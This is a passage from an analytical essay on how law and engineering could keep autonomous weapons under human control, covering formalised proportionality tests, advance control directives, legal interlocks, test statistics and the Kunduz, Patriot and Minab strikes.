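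The governor is now of historical interest. In *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes the 2007 report, which called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". Arkin later told Robohub, a robotics news site, that his group had developed a version of the governor for health care. Later proposals for weapons have still kept the division between software that suggests an action and software that checks it.

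### Legal tests as formulas

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers apply this division to the whole targeting process. They wrote the paper for the 2022 COINE workshop on norms and ethics in systems of interacting software agents. In their hypothetical system, software does everything a commander would do. They claim only that a programmer could in principle lay out all the legal tests in one structure, not that anyone could build the system.

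A learned part of the system, possibly a neural network, works out which attacks are available and predicts their results. An explicit part then applies the legal tests in logic that a person can read. Kwik and colleagues accept that the learned part may be fairly opaque, because the law sets no rigid standard for how a commander estimates harm or advantage. But they want the tests themselves to be open to inspection.

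Their model gives each possible attack a number for military advantage (*MA*) and another for incidental harm to civilians (*IH*). Three formulas use these numbers:

- Choice of target: if two attacks would bring a similar *MA*, select the one with the lower *IH*.
- Proportionality: an attack is legal if *IH* ÷ *MA* ≤ *p*, where *p* is the highest acceptable ratio.
- Minimisation: select the attack with the lowest *IH* ÷ *MA*.

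Other modules remove attacks that would break a weapons treaty or fail to meet the commander's goals. The system then ranks the remaining attacks by military advantage.

The paper contains no worked example, so this one and its scores are invented. A launcher and a truck full of rockets stand in a farmyard. The software lists three options and predicts what each would achieve. A small missile has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the launcher, which is worth 50 points, so the missile's expected advantage is 0.8 × 50 = 40. The software estimates civilian deaths the same way.

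| Option | Expected advantage (*MA*) | Expected civilian deaths (*IH*) | *IH* ÷ *MA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb on the launcher and the truck | 80 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Small missile on the launcher | 40 | 3 | 0.075 |
| Wait and strike the launcher after it leaves | 20 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Suppose *p* is 0.1 and the commander wants at least 30 points of advantage. All three options pass the proportionality test. Waiting has the lowest ratio, so it alone passes the minimisation test, but it falls short of the commander's goal because the launcher may escape. The model applies each test to the full list of options, and an attack must pass every test. No option does, so the system does not attack.

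This outcome is safe but odd. An engineer could avoid it by removing options that miss the commander's goal before running the minimisation test. The system would then choose the large bomb, with four expected deaths, over the missile, with three, because the formula minimises harm per point of advantage, whereas Article 57 refers to minimising harm. Kwik and colleagues argue that a commander may reject a precaution that gives up too much military advantage, which is a partial defence of the formula. Whether that justifies a fourth expected death is a legal judgement, but here it would depend on the order in which an engineer ran the two tests.

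The model also assumes that someone or something can supply the following:

- A complete list of options. If the software never considers waiting, the minimisation test cannot select it.
- The probability of each result, which includes how the people on the farm will behave.
- Scores for advantage and harm. People would label many possible results with scores, and the software would learn to predict the score of a new one.
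- The threshold *p*, for which the law provides no figure.
- The status of the target. None of the three formulas tests whether it is a military objective, and Kwik and colleagues concede that distinguishing combatants from civilians may remain very difficult.

The scores probably matter most. Whoever labels the training data settles part of the proportionality judgement, perhaps years in advance and without knowing anything about this farm. A commander who thought that destroying the launcher was worth only 25 points that day would have to notice that the assigned score was higher and correct it.

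Kwik and colleagues outline how to verify a system but did not build one. Engineers would measure the accuracy of the learned part statistically, for each sensor and each task. The explicit part would need both formal and legal verification, which Kwik and colleagues left to later work.

### Directives modelled on medical care

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that a commander direct a weapon through an advance control directive during periods when nobody can usefully intervene. This is similar to an advance care directive, in which a person records which medical treatments they would accept or refuse if they later became unable to decide. Intervention may be impractical because the system acts faster than people can follow, because it acts so slowly that nobody can keep paying attention, or because there are too many systems to supervise at once. Devitt argues that any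 justified use of a weapon should have a directive that sets out the justification, but takes no position on whether any particular weapon is justified.

The commander would prepare it with legal advisers, engineers, experienced operators and specialists in simulation and decision-making. They would rehearse the mission in simulation and change its speed to suit human attention. A cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds would run slowly enough for people to examine each decision, and weeks of an underwater patrol would pass quickly. The team would then record:

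- what the system can do, where it is vulnerable and in what terrain and weather it should work
- which missions the directive authorises, and within what limits
- the legal obligations that apply
- the commander's goals, values and willingness to accept risk
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which behaviour the commander has authorised
- safety procedures, plans for recovering a damaged system, and what it must log for later review

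The limits should also cover inaction. Devitt gives the example of an autonomous vessel that comes near a stranded boat carrying citizens of its own country. Helping them might reveal the vessel's position. If the directive doesn't cover this case, the vessel may sail past because nobody considered whether it should help.

Devitt also applies the medical idea of informed consent to commanders. A patient's signature has little value if the doctors withheld important facts or the patient was not mentally capable of deciding. Courts and doctors give more weight to a directive that follows sustained conversations with experts than to a casual remark. By the same reasoning, a commander who received partial information designed to get a signature has not made a free decision and could not, in Devitt's view, bear moral responsibility for the result. Commanders would need training in probability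 and the system's behaviour, and each state would decide how to test them. An engineer who knows that a crane can match the profile would have to tell the commander before the commander signed.

The comparison's most important failure is that a patient consents to risks to their own body, while a commander authorises force against other people, who have agreed to nothing. Devitt acknowledges that the commander may be in no physical danger, but replies that commanders still risk legal liability and moral injury, the psychological harm of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. Those risks may give commanders a reason to take care, but they do not make a commander's approval equivalent to consent from anyone on the ground.

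When a patient's condition differs from what a medical directive describes, a relative or doctor can consider what the patient would have wanted. A weapon that is out of contact has only its software, which compares the situation with the scenarios the team rehearsed. If a flooded road sends families through the hills, the situation may not resemble any of those scenarios.

Devitt reports extensive evidence that care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, even with human readers. People find it very hard to foresee the decisions that will arise, and clinical conditions change quickly. She thinks directives may work better for weapons because designers can restrict what a weapon does, and because a machine will not reconsider the agreement. This is convincing for a torpedo with one kind of target in open water, but in a populated area the inability to reconsider is part of the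 problem.

As far as Devitt's chapter shows, nobody has tested such a directive in an operation. She points to an existing American war-gaming tool that can delay messages and corrupt sensor data, which trainers could adapt for rehearsals. She leaves the directive's legal form to later work and does not explain how engineers would turn a statement of the commander's values into something software can check. Without that step, the directive is a thorough mission file with higher standards for the person who signs it. That would still be an improvement if it stopped commanders from signing after a ten-minute briefing.

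### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) presents the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which is meant to provide the missing connection between the signed document and the software. The architecture deals mainly with commercial AI agents that make payments, exchange data or enter contracts for companies, but one chapter applies it to armed forces.

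Each system would have an entry in an official register that connects it to a legal person, which for a military system is the defence organisation. A linked mandate names the accountable officer and the authority that officer has delegated. The rules of engagement and the mission plan become what Blycha and colleagues call smart legal instruments, which pair paragraphs of ordinary text with clauses that software can execute. Before the system acts, a program called the legal interlock checks the proposed act against these clauses and allows it, denies it or escalates it to a named person. A log records each verdict, the version of the instrument used and any human approval.

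Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in alpine terrain. A planner writes the operation order in its usual format and adds the executable clauses. The officer's approval puts the plan into legal effect and records who set its limits. Four clauses go to a dedicated chip in the drone, which tests every manoeuvre against them even when the mountains block the radio link. Two more run at headquarters, where software checks the drone's records once contact returns. If headquarters withdraws the mission's authority while the drone is out of contact, the drone stops acting under the plan when it receives the message.

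For weapons, they claim several advantages:

- An attack outside the approved area, period or target types would be denied in hardware, even without a link.
- Certain attacks could require separate approval from the interlocks of designated officers, such as a commander and a legal officer, so that one compromised component could not authorise force.
- A system that passes authority to others, for example in a swarm, could never pass on more than it has.
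- If a software update changed the weapon after its legal review, the next check would detect this and could withdraw its authority.
- An inquiry could establish who authorised an engagement, under which order and on what data.

The claim about hardware largely overlaps with ordinary mission settings. The architecture would add a way to trace each limit to the order it came from and the officer who approved it. The requirement for separate approvals is harder to meet if the link is lost, since the munition presumably could not receive them.

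There is little evidence so far that any of this works. Blycha and colleagues say that a version is running in simulations at a supercomputing facility, which compare the harm AI agents cause under the architecture with the harm they cause under existing controls. They have not yet reported quantitative results, including the delay the interlock adds. They describe their statements about which failures it should prevent as "design claims" that still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks on the system. They leave its application to lethal autonomous weapons to another paper, so a rescue drone is the closest they come to a worked military case.

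They also state limits. Poorly drafted instruments can do more harm than they prevent. If an officer approves an escalated act without thinking about it, the log will record the approval but nothing will stop it. The commander and the legal officer still make the judgements of distinction and proportionality. The interlock could therefore confirm that a launcher is inside the approved area at 11:40, but it would respond to the families in the farmyard only if someone had written a clause about them and a sensor could detect them.

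### What a formal proof can establish

A formal proof uses mathematics to show that a program has a certain property for every input that its model allows, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample of inputs. Suppose engineers prove that the software never orders an attack on a position that the navigation system places outside the boundary. If the enemy feeds the navigation system a false position, the munition may still strike a village two kilometres outside the boundary. This would not invalidate the proof, which does not cover whether the navigation system's positions are accurate.

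The farmyard case has the same weakness. The small missile passed the proportionality test because 3 ÷ 40 is 0.075, below the limit of 0.1. If the prediction missed several people asleep indoors and the expected number of deaths was really five, the ratio would be 0.125 and the attack should fail the test. The software would still approve it, because it would be applying the rule correctly to a wrong prediction.

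An enemy can deceive the software that identifies targets. Devitt describes a sensor that reports 95 per cent confidence that it has detected an enemy truck when only cardboard decoys are present. The figure measures how well the image matches what the software has learned, which may have little to do with what is on the road. Under Blycha and colleagues' architecture, the interlock would reject an image whose digital fingerprint had changed. This could catch tampering with the file, but an authentic photograph of a cardboard truck would pass the fingerprint check.

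The rule could be wrong even if the sensors were perfect. Kwik and colleagues' formula for choosing between targets, as printed, contains such a slip. It compares attacks in pairs. If attack A brings a similar advantage to attack B with less harm, the software selects A. Otherwise it selects B. When the two advantages are very different, the result depends on which attack the software lists first. Article 57 requires no such choice, and the description elsewhere in the paper makes the intended rule clear. The slip is easy to correct, but a program proven to follow the printed formula exactly would still misapply the law.

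Open-ended legal terms cause more trouble than mistakes in a formula. Lawyers have no complete definition of "excessive" that an engineer could copy, so correcting the formula won't settle what the word means in the case of a herder and a half-empty launcher. Lawyers argue from the circumstances, and new circumstances can produce new arguments. Someone who writes "*IH* ÷ *MA* ≤ 0.1" has chosen one possible meaning and fixed it in advance.

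Proof is most useful for properties of the software itself. Blycha and colleagues want to prove that authority never increases as one system delegates to another. This property suits proof well because it concerns permissions stored in the software and doesn't depend on recognising anything in the world. A limit on the number of engagements also suits proof, at least if the software counts each release correctly. For a rule such as "never attack a hospital", engineers could prove only that the munition avoids every place its data labels as a hospital.

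DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has taken another approach in its ASIMOV programme, which aims to develop benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how well an autonomous system handles it. A benchmark could reveal harmful behaviour that complies with every written rule. People would still have to decide which behaviour counts as correct, so the disagreement over "excessive" would recur in the scoring.

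Supporters of explicit rules can reasonably reply that people make these judgements anyway, and a written rule at least shows others what they decided. A legal adviser can read the governor's prohibition on attacks near landmarks, ask what distance counts as near, and object that the map omits village cemeteries. She could not do this with a neural network that had learned from examples when to fire, because no part of it states the rule. Kwik and colleagues separate the legal tests from the learned part for this reason, and Devitt expects investigators to compare an unreasonable action with the directive afterwards. The slip in the formula also supports the reply, since a reader can find it by working through the formula on paper.

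The reply is strongest where a rule is short and uses facts that people can check, such as a boundary, a time or a list of protected places, and weaker for proportionality. As with a bare "400 metres" in the mission settings, a reviewer who sees only that *p* is 0.1 cannot tell why anyone chose it, or what the people who labelled the training data thought a launcher was worth. The number also looks more exact than the judgement behind it. If the file also records that engineers have formally verified the software, a busy adviser may take that as an answer to the legal question, which the engineers never considered. To challenge 0.1, she would need a few worked cases, such as the farmyard, that show how many deaths it would permit.

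## Checking that the weapon will carry out the approved decision

Between approval and activation, someone has to check that the weapon on the launcher matches the commander's decision. A sound approval and well-chosen settings are of little use if the munition launches with last month's no-strike list or yesterday's limits still in its memory. In 2015, an American gunship crew destroyed a hospital that the US military had correctly entered on its no-strike list almost a year earlier, and nobody who could have stopped the attack checked the target against the list in time.

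### Six checks before activation

For the munition that will search the hills, the checks could run as follows:

1. **Conditions.** Planners compare the mission with the conditions in which reviewers and testers examined the weapon, including terrain, weather, jamming and the kinds of civilian vehicle present.
2. **Loaded files.** The operator confirms that the munition holds the right software version, target profile and no-strike list. The munition itself should report this, because the planning computer knows only what it sent.
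3. **Rehearsal.** The staff runs the plan in simulation with the actual settings and adds awkward events, such as a late launch or a failed link.
4. **Display.** The screen shows the limits in terms that the operator can compare with the order.
5. **Confirmation.** The operator accepts the limits, ideally after a second person has read them against the order.
6. **Record.** The system stores the settings, the file versions, the names of those who confirmed them and any warnings they overrode.

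The display check matters because a duration setting can match the order and still let the munition search outside the approved hours. Suppose the order allows attacks between 10:00 and 12:00, and the munition is set to run for 7,200 seconds from activation. Both periods are two hours, so an operator comparing them will find that they match. But if the launch slips to 10:30, the munition will keep searching until 12:30, half an hour after the approval ends. A screen that showed "stops at 12:30" would make the mistake obvious.

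Parts of this list are documented practice. The 2023 US directive on autonomy in weapons requires realistic testing. It also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, that show the system's status, and that give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Gunship crews read coordinates back over the radio, and their aircraft record voice and video. After the hospital attack, the US military began loading its no-strike data onto aircraft in Afghanistan before take-off.

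Other parts are still proposals. Devitt wants commanders to rehearse missions in simulation before they sign a directive, and Blycha and colleagues want software to detect automatically that a weapon has changed since its legal review. Comparing each mission with the test conditions is only partly a proposal, since any careful planner would attempt it but may not have the information. Letendre suggests that lawyers ask engineers how a system's autonomy varies with its mission and surroundings, how they tested it and what the highest expected level of autonomy is. Planners need the answers in the mission file because they will have no time to find the engineers just before a launch.

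### What a clean test record can show

Suppose the munition completes 300 independent test runs without attacking the wrong object. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 runs without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and at any higher failure rate the chance would be smaller. Statisticians therefore put the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 1 per cent.

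The exact bound is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is 0.99 per cent. When the number of clean runs, *n*, is large, 3 ÷ *n* gives nearly the same answer. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the tests have not shown that it is.

Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on how often the force will use the weapon. If each mission carried a 1 per cent risk of a wrongful attack, a force that flew 100 missions would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000. Few armed forces could afford that many live flights. A single failure in the original 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

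The result covers only conditions like those in the test. If 280 of the 300 runs were in clear weather and 20 in fog, the bound for fog is about 14 per cent. The runs must also be independent. Three hundred passes over the same ten trucks may reveal little more about trucks in general than ten passes would, and ten clean runs give a bound of about 26 per cent. A reviewer who sees "300 runs, no failures" should ask how many different trucks, places and days the runs covered.

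Learned recognition makes it harder to tell which conditions are alike. An engineer who has tested a mechanical fuze at 10 and 30 degrees can be fairly confident about 20 degrees. Image-recognition software may rely on features that nobody has identified, so it could recognize muddy and clean trucks correctly but mistake a truck carrying pipes for a launcher. Testers can't easily tell which differences affect the software's results, so they can't be sure they have tested for all of them.

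Software updates also weaken the inference, because the 300 runs tested the old version. The US directive requires new testing after changes, including regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether an update has broken something. Regression tests are useful, but if engineers keep adjusting the software until it passes the same 300 cases, those cases stop being an independent sample. A new version needs some tests that its developers have never seen.

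Weapons that share information are also harder to check. If five munitions exchange target reports and one mistakes a crane for a launcher, the others may treat its report as confirmation and attack the crane too, although each would have ignored it when flying alone. Testing each munition on its own 300 times would never reveal this. The number of situations to check also grows quickly with the number of munitions. Five munitions that can each be in ten states have 100,000 possible combinations.

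Engineers could cheaply complete 30,000 of the missing runs overnight in a simulator, but the bound would then describe only how the munition behaves in the simulator. If the simulated farmers never cover their trucks with tarpaulins, no number of runs will show how the munition behaves when real farmers do. Simulated results are much more convincing if engineers have first used the simulator to predict the results of live flights correctly.

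### How Kunduz hospital lost the protection of the no-strike list

The medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF) opened a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in August 2011. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directed American operations in the region, added the hospital to the no-strike database in October 2014. The Taliban seized most of the city in late September 2015, and MSF sent the hospital's coordinates to American and NATO headquarters. At least 35 people received the coordinates by email before the airstrike on the hospital, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016).

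American special forces and their Afghan partners had meanwhile fought their way to the city's police headquarters. On the evening of 2 October, the Afghans told the American commander there that they would clear a former intelligence compound about 500 metres away. An AC-130U flew in to support them. This is a crewed gunship that circles its target and fires sideways.

The no-strike list never reached the gunship's crew, for several reasons. The procedure for approving operations did not require staff to consult the list, and no specific plan covered that night. The gunship took off 69 minutes early in response to an emergency, so the crew missed their briefing and left without charts of protected sites. The aircraft's guidance systems did not contain no-strike data for Kunduz. An officer emailed the crew new material that gave the hospital's location, but the aircraft's data link failed,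 so the email never arrived. Headquarters did not check whether the crew had received it, and did not read the information out over the radio, which still worked.

The crew then misidentified the target. They believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved to an orbit about eight miles from the mission area, where their sensors were less accurate. A controller on the ground gave them the correct coordinates of the intelligence compound, but from that distance the camera pointed at an open field about 300 metres from the compound. The crew looked for a large compound near the field and found the hospital. They asked whether this was the target, and 15 seconds later the controller said it was. Neither he nor the commander could see either building, and they did not tell the crew. Nobody read out the coordinates of the compound the crew was watching.

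The crew almost discovered the mistake when the gunship returned to its normal orbit. The camera operator entered the coordinates again and saw a different compound, the correct one. He told the others that he wanted to be completely sure before anyone declared people hostile. The navigator did not tell the controller about this second compound. He said only that the coordinates had led to a field, and asked for a description of the target. The controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side, which fitted the hospital better than the intelligence compound. From then on, the crew relied on the description instead of the coordinates.

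At 02:07 the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram Airfield, and less than a minute later they opened fire. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan at the time, explained in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015) that staff at the headquarters knew where the hospital was and had access to the no-strike list, but did not realise that the coordinates were the hospital's. They believed that the troops needed immediate support, and they did not acknowledge the message or plot the position. The command had no single system for checking proposed targets against the list.

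MSF began telephoning military officers at about 02:19. Staff at one headquarters asked the gunship's crew whether they were hitting the trauma hospital to the south. The crew replied, accurately, that all their fire was landing in and around a T-shaped building, which was the hospital. An officer rang MSF again to confirm the location, and at 02:33 he told his operations centre that the gunship was hitting the hospital. Nobody had ordered the crew to pause during these checks, and they kept firing until 02:37.

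The crew had watched the hospital for 68 minutes and fired 211 rounds in about half an hour. The investigators counted at least 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders (2016) later put the number at 42, including 14 of its staff.

The Kunduz gunship had a crew, and people chose the building, so the attack cannot show how often an autonomous weapon would make such a mistake, or whether one would have done better that night. A munition that carried the no-strike list might have blocked an attack on the hospital. But from the distant orbit, its measurement of the hospital's position could have been off by a few hundred metres, which might have put the building outside the protected area on its map.

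The case is better evidence about what happens before a weapon fires. An autonomous munition would depend on the same databases and emails, and people would launch it in the same hurry. A correct database entry protects people only if the weapon or its operator can compare the target with it. The camera operator doubted the target because the coordinates and the description pointed to different buildings, and people could still have acted on his doubts. An autonomous weapon would stop for that reason only if its designers had made such a conflict an abort condition.

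According to CENTCOM (2016), the military afterwards verified the coordinates of MSF's and similar facilities and loaded the no-strike database onto aircraft before take-off, so that crews would depend less on communications in flight. Preloading the database directly addresses the failed email, but the crew's copy can become outdated as soon as it is loaded.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an air-defence system that the US Army introduced in the 1980s. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them by how they fly. Operators can approve each launch, or supervise an automatic mode in which the system engages without their approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

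The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The Ministry of Defence summarised the British board of inquiry's account in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

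Programmers had based the classification criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, so the criteria were very broad, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. The criteria resembled a crude target profile, except that the software matched a flight path instead of a shape.

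The Tornado probably did not answer the query because its identification equipment had lost power. The Patriot crew could have learned about the aircraft in other ways, but their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and did not have the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft was returning.

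The crew followed the rules of engagement and their training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system but had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A person approved the launch but had little information beyond the classification on the screen, so the approval added very little independent judgement.

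On 2 April, another Patriot battery classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the operating mode in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, a headquarters ordered the battery to make its launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were. The order was meant to prepare for a decision, but in that mode it allowed the system to fire without one. A display that read "ready: will fire without further approval" might have prevented this.

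In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators were trained to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. In 2003 the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The 60 or so batteries in the region could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

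No feasible test programme would have ruled out errors that rare. The testers would have needed about three million runs without an error to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to one in a million. They could more easily have noticed the failures of the identification equipment, which the task force said had already appeared in many training exercises. The task force's remedies included giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

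People might not have identified the aircraft any better than Patriot did. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and killed all 290 people on board. Work blames the crew's cognitive overload and thinks better automation might have prevented the mistake. That is plausible, because software can combine radar tracks and flight schedules faster than a frightened crew can. But the software would have to receive the schedules, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a capable system with almost no outside information.

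### A correct launch against an outdated target

On 28 February 2026, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed scores of children. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. According to people familiar with the findings, American forces were attacking an adjacent base that had once included the school building, and officers had used outdated data to create the coordinates for a Tomahawk missile. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the main points with a US official and a person familiar with the targeting. Reuters (2026) also cited two sources on the use of outdated data, and reported that the Pentagon said the matter was still under investigation.

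These accounts agree, but they rest on unnamed sources and a preliminary finding. The United States had not released its findings by 8 July, when The New Arab published *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The article relayed a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development software had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had ignored the warnings to move faster.

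A Tomahawk that flies to chosen coordinates is not an autonomous weapon system, but if the reports are right, the case exposes a gap in the six checks. An operator who compared the missile's coordinates with the order would have found a match, because the error was in the order itself. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, told The Intercept (2026) that work on a target only starts with initial imagery and intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

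The check on loaded files should therefore include the age of the evidence as well as the version of the file. A no-strike list updated this morning may still contain a survey from ten years ago. When evidence is old, the software can display a warning that staff may dismiss, or block the target until a named person enters a newer observation. Blocking would delay some legitimate attacks, and a hurried officer could enter a careless observation, but the record would at least show who entered it.

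### Secrecy, incompatible systems and ambiguous words

Even a conscientious staff may lack the information it needs for these checks. Armed forces keep test results and target signatures secret because an enemy who knew which features the software looks for could disguise its launchers or build decoys that look like them. A legal adviser still needs some of the test results, so a workable compromise might be to give her the error rates, the test conditions and the known failures, such as the crane, but withhold the signatures.

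Outsiders have much less evidence to work with. CENTCOM described more than 3,000 pages of evidence on Kunduz, much of it classified, and the published report has gaps where it discusses the gunship's sensors and communications. An independent engineer can learn from the report that the camera pointed at the wrong place, but cannot work out exactly why.

Manufacturers may also refuse to show a buyer how their recognition software works. The buyer can still fly 300 runs and count the failures without the source code, but will find it hard to predict which new conditions could cause failures, and may not learn what an update has changed. A contract could require the manufacturer to announce every change, supply its test data and let the buyer keep the previous version until the new one has passed testing.

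Coalition operations add the problem of incompatible systems. In Kunduz, MSF supplied latitudes and longitudes, while the gunship's crew reported its target in a military grid system. Software converts between them instantly, but the same building's coordinates look quite different in the two formats, and a tired officer has little chance of noticing a match. The Afghans' description of their target reached the Americans through an interpreter. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan recommended a procedure that would specify which intelligence systems to use, how they would work together and who was responsible for the key entries. It also found that the commander on the ground was unsure which authorities he was operating under, because the NATO and American missions had separate rules of engagement.

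Similar problems would affect a shared no-strike list for autonomous weapons. One ally might store a hospital as a single point and another as an outline of its grounds. If a munition reads only points, it may avoid the main building but attack a generator in the courtyard. The allies could test for this before an operation by loading the same twenty protected sites into every system and comparing the resulting maps.

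People can also agree on a sentence and mean different things by it. Letendre describes several American scales for autonomy that are based on different criteria. One sets the level by whether people or the machine make the decisions. Another measures only what the machine could do alone, and a machine that can plan and then act on its plan counts as fully autonomous. An unarmed supply truck that chooses its own route might qualify, but the US directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system would exclude it. In 2012 the Defense Science Board recommended abandoning levels of autonomy, but they have remained in use. The British inquiry into the Tornado used "autonomous" in another sense, for a Patriot battery operating without its normal link to headquarters.

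"Verified" is probably more dangerous on a checklist, because lawyers apply it to targets and software engineers apply it to programs that meet their specifications. An engineer could truthfully tick "target recognition verified" because the software passed its tests, and the lawyer could take this to mean that someone had looked at the target. A longer entry would avoid the confusion: "Software version 4.2 passed its recognition tests on 3 May. Nobody has observed the launchers since 5 May."

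## Changes between approval and engagement

A munition can pass every check at 10:00 and still strike in circumstances that nobody approved, because people and vehicles keep moving while it flies. In 2021, Boulanin and colleagues left three questions about this open:

- How far ahead of an attack may people assess whether it would be lawful?
- When may they assume that the assessment still holds after activation?
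- Does someone have to keep assessing, or assess again, once the weapon is active?

### Answers since 2021

Neither states nor the ICRC have specified how many hours or minutes may pass between the legal assessment and the strike. When the study came out, the dominant view among states seemed to be that the assessment must be closer to the strike when the area is less predictable and civilians are more likely to be there. In 2020, the chair of the UN talks had written in a summary that human control needed to be "reasonably temporally proximate to an attack". This probably rules out a judgement made in March for a flight in May, but it doesn't help a commander choose between thirty minutes and three hours.

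The ICRC wants users to judge the legality of every possible strike when they activate the weapon. This assessment covers only the changes that users could reasonably foresee and have allowed for. The risk that some other change will invalidate it grows with the size of the area, the length of the operation and the pace of change on the ground. A commander who cannot shorten the operation might still reduce the risk by shrinking the area.

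On the third question, Sari holds that target verification continues after activation. Several of the military manuals he cites support him, at least on the need for current information. The British manual requires staff to review target lists constantly, because a building that houses an enemy headquarters may stop being a military objective once the headquarters moves. The Danish and Norwegian manuals add that a target on an approved list must also be supported by sufficiently current intelligence, and that staff must keep reassessing it until the attack. A headquarters can follow these rules by crossing an entry off its list, but they are harder to follow when the munition is already out of contact.

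States have said less in their joint text. According to Sari, the June 2026 draft calls for human judgement and control but adds that this does not imply constant direct control. The draft does not specify which changes would require a new assessment. The ICRC notes that the July version would prohibit using a weapon whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. That ban would seem to cover a search too long for anyone to foresee its effects, so the draft may indirectly answer the second question.

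### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to stop once it is apparent that it would be unlawful, but doesn't specify who must stop it. The duty cannot rest with planners alone, because earlier observations may prove partly wrong and circumstances may have changed profoundly by the time the attack is launched. The ICRC gave these reasons in its 1973 commentary on the draft protocol, which Sari cites, for treating those who launch an attack separately from those who plan it. The British manual places the precautions on anyone with discretion over how the attack is carried out, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier.

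For the munition in the hills, that means the commander who can order a recall and the operator who can send it. An analyst who sees a bus on another drone's camera cannot stop the attack herself. But her report may make the problem apparent to someone who can, so she needs a direct line to the operator.

The duty applies only if someone learns of the problem and stopping the attack is feasible. In this context, the ICRC takes "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. Suppose a patrol radios that a bus has entered the search area, but the enemy is jamming the munition's link. The operator knows about the bus but cannot stop the munition. If the patrol had been somewhere else, nobody would have known about the bus.

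The operator does not break the duty to cancel at 11:40 in either case, because nobody has to do the impossible. The legal question is then whether the users expected jamming at 10:00, and whether they could have sent a weapon that they could still stop. The ICRC argues that the duty to choose the least harmful means may sometimes require users to choose an autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that does not. A commander also cannot escape the duty to cancel by leaving the area unwatched so that no reason to cancel becomes apparent, because attackers must do everything feasible to obtain the information they need.

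States disagree about whether a party that must be able to cancel an attack also has a duty to supervise it live. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states and experts think it does, because being able to cancel an attack requires watching it. Others reply that this reading could outlaw "fire and forget" missiles, which armed forces have used for decades and cannot recall after launch. They also doubt that a supervisor adds much when fighting happens at machine speed, and point out that automated air defences may sometimes take precautions better than people.

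The comparison with missiles is persuasive for a forty-second flight towards a target that a person has just seen. It is much weaker for a munition that searches for two hours, because far more can change in that time. A person can accept that some weapons cannot be recalled without accepting that they may go unsupervised however long they operate.

Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a new attack presumably requires new legal assessments, whereas resuming a suspended one may not. If the operator changes the target profile during the flight, it is hard to say whether the attack is new or resumed. Suppose she suspends the search at 10:40 because of a bus and wants to resume at 11:20. Whether or not lawyers consider this a new attack, someone should look at the hills again first, because the bus showed that the original assumption about traffic was wrong.

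### How a time limit carries part of the judgement

The following example is invented. A commander approves a search because a drone has just shown that the area contains no civilian vehicles. Such vehicles enter at random, on average one every two hours. If they arrive independently and at a steady average rate *r*, the chance that at least one has entered after time *t* is:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

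Here *r* is 0.5 vehicles an hour. After 15 minutes, or 0.25 hours, *rt* is 0.125 and the chance is about 12 per cent.

| Time since the area was clear | Chance that at least one vehicle has entered |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4% |
| 15 minutes | 12% |
| 30 minutes | 22% |
| 1 hour | 39% |
| 2 hours | 63% |

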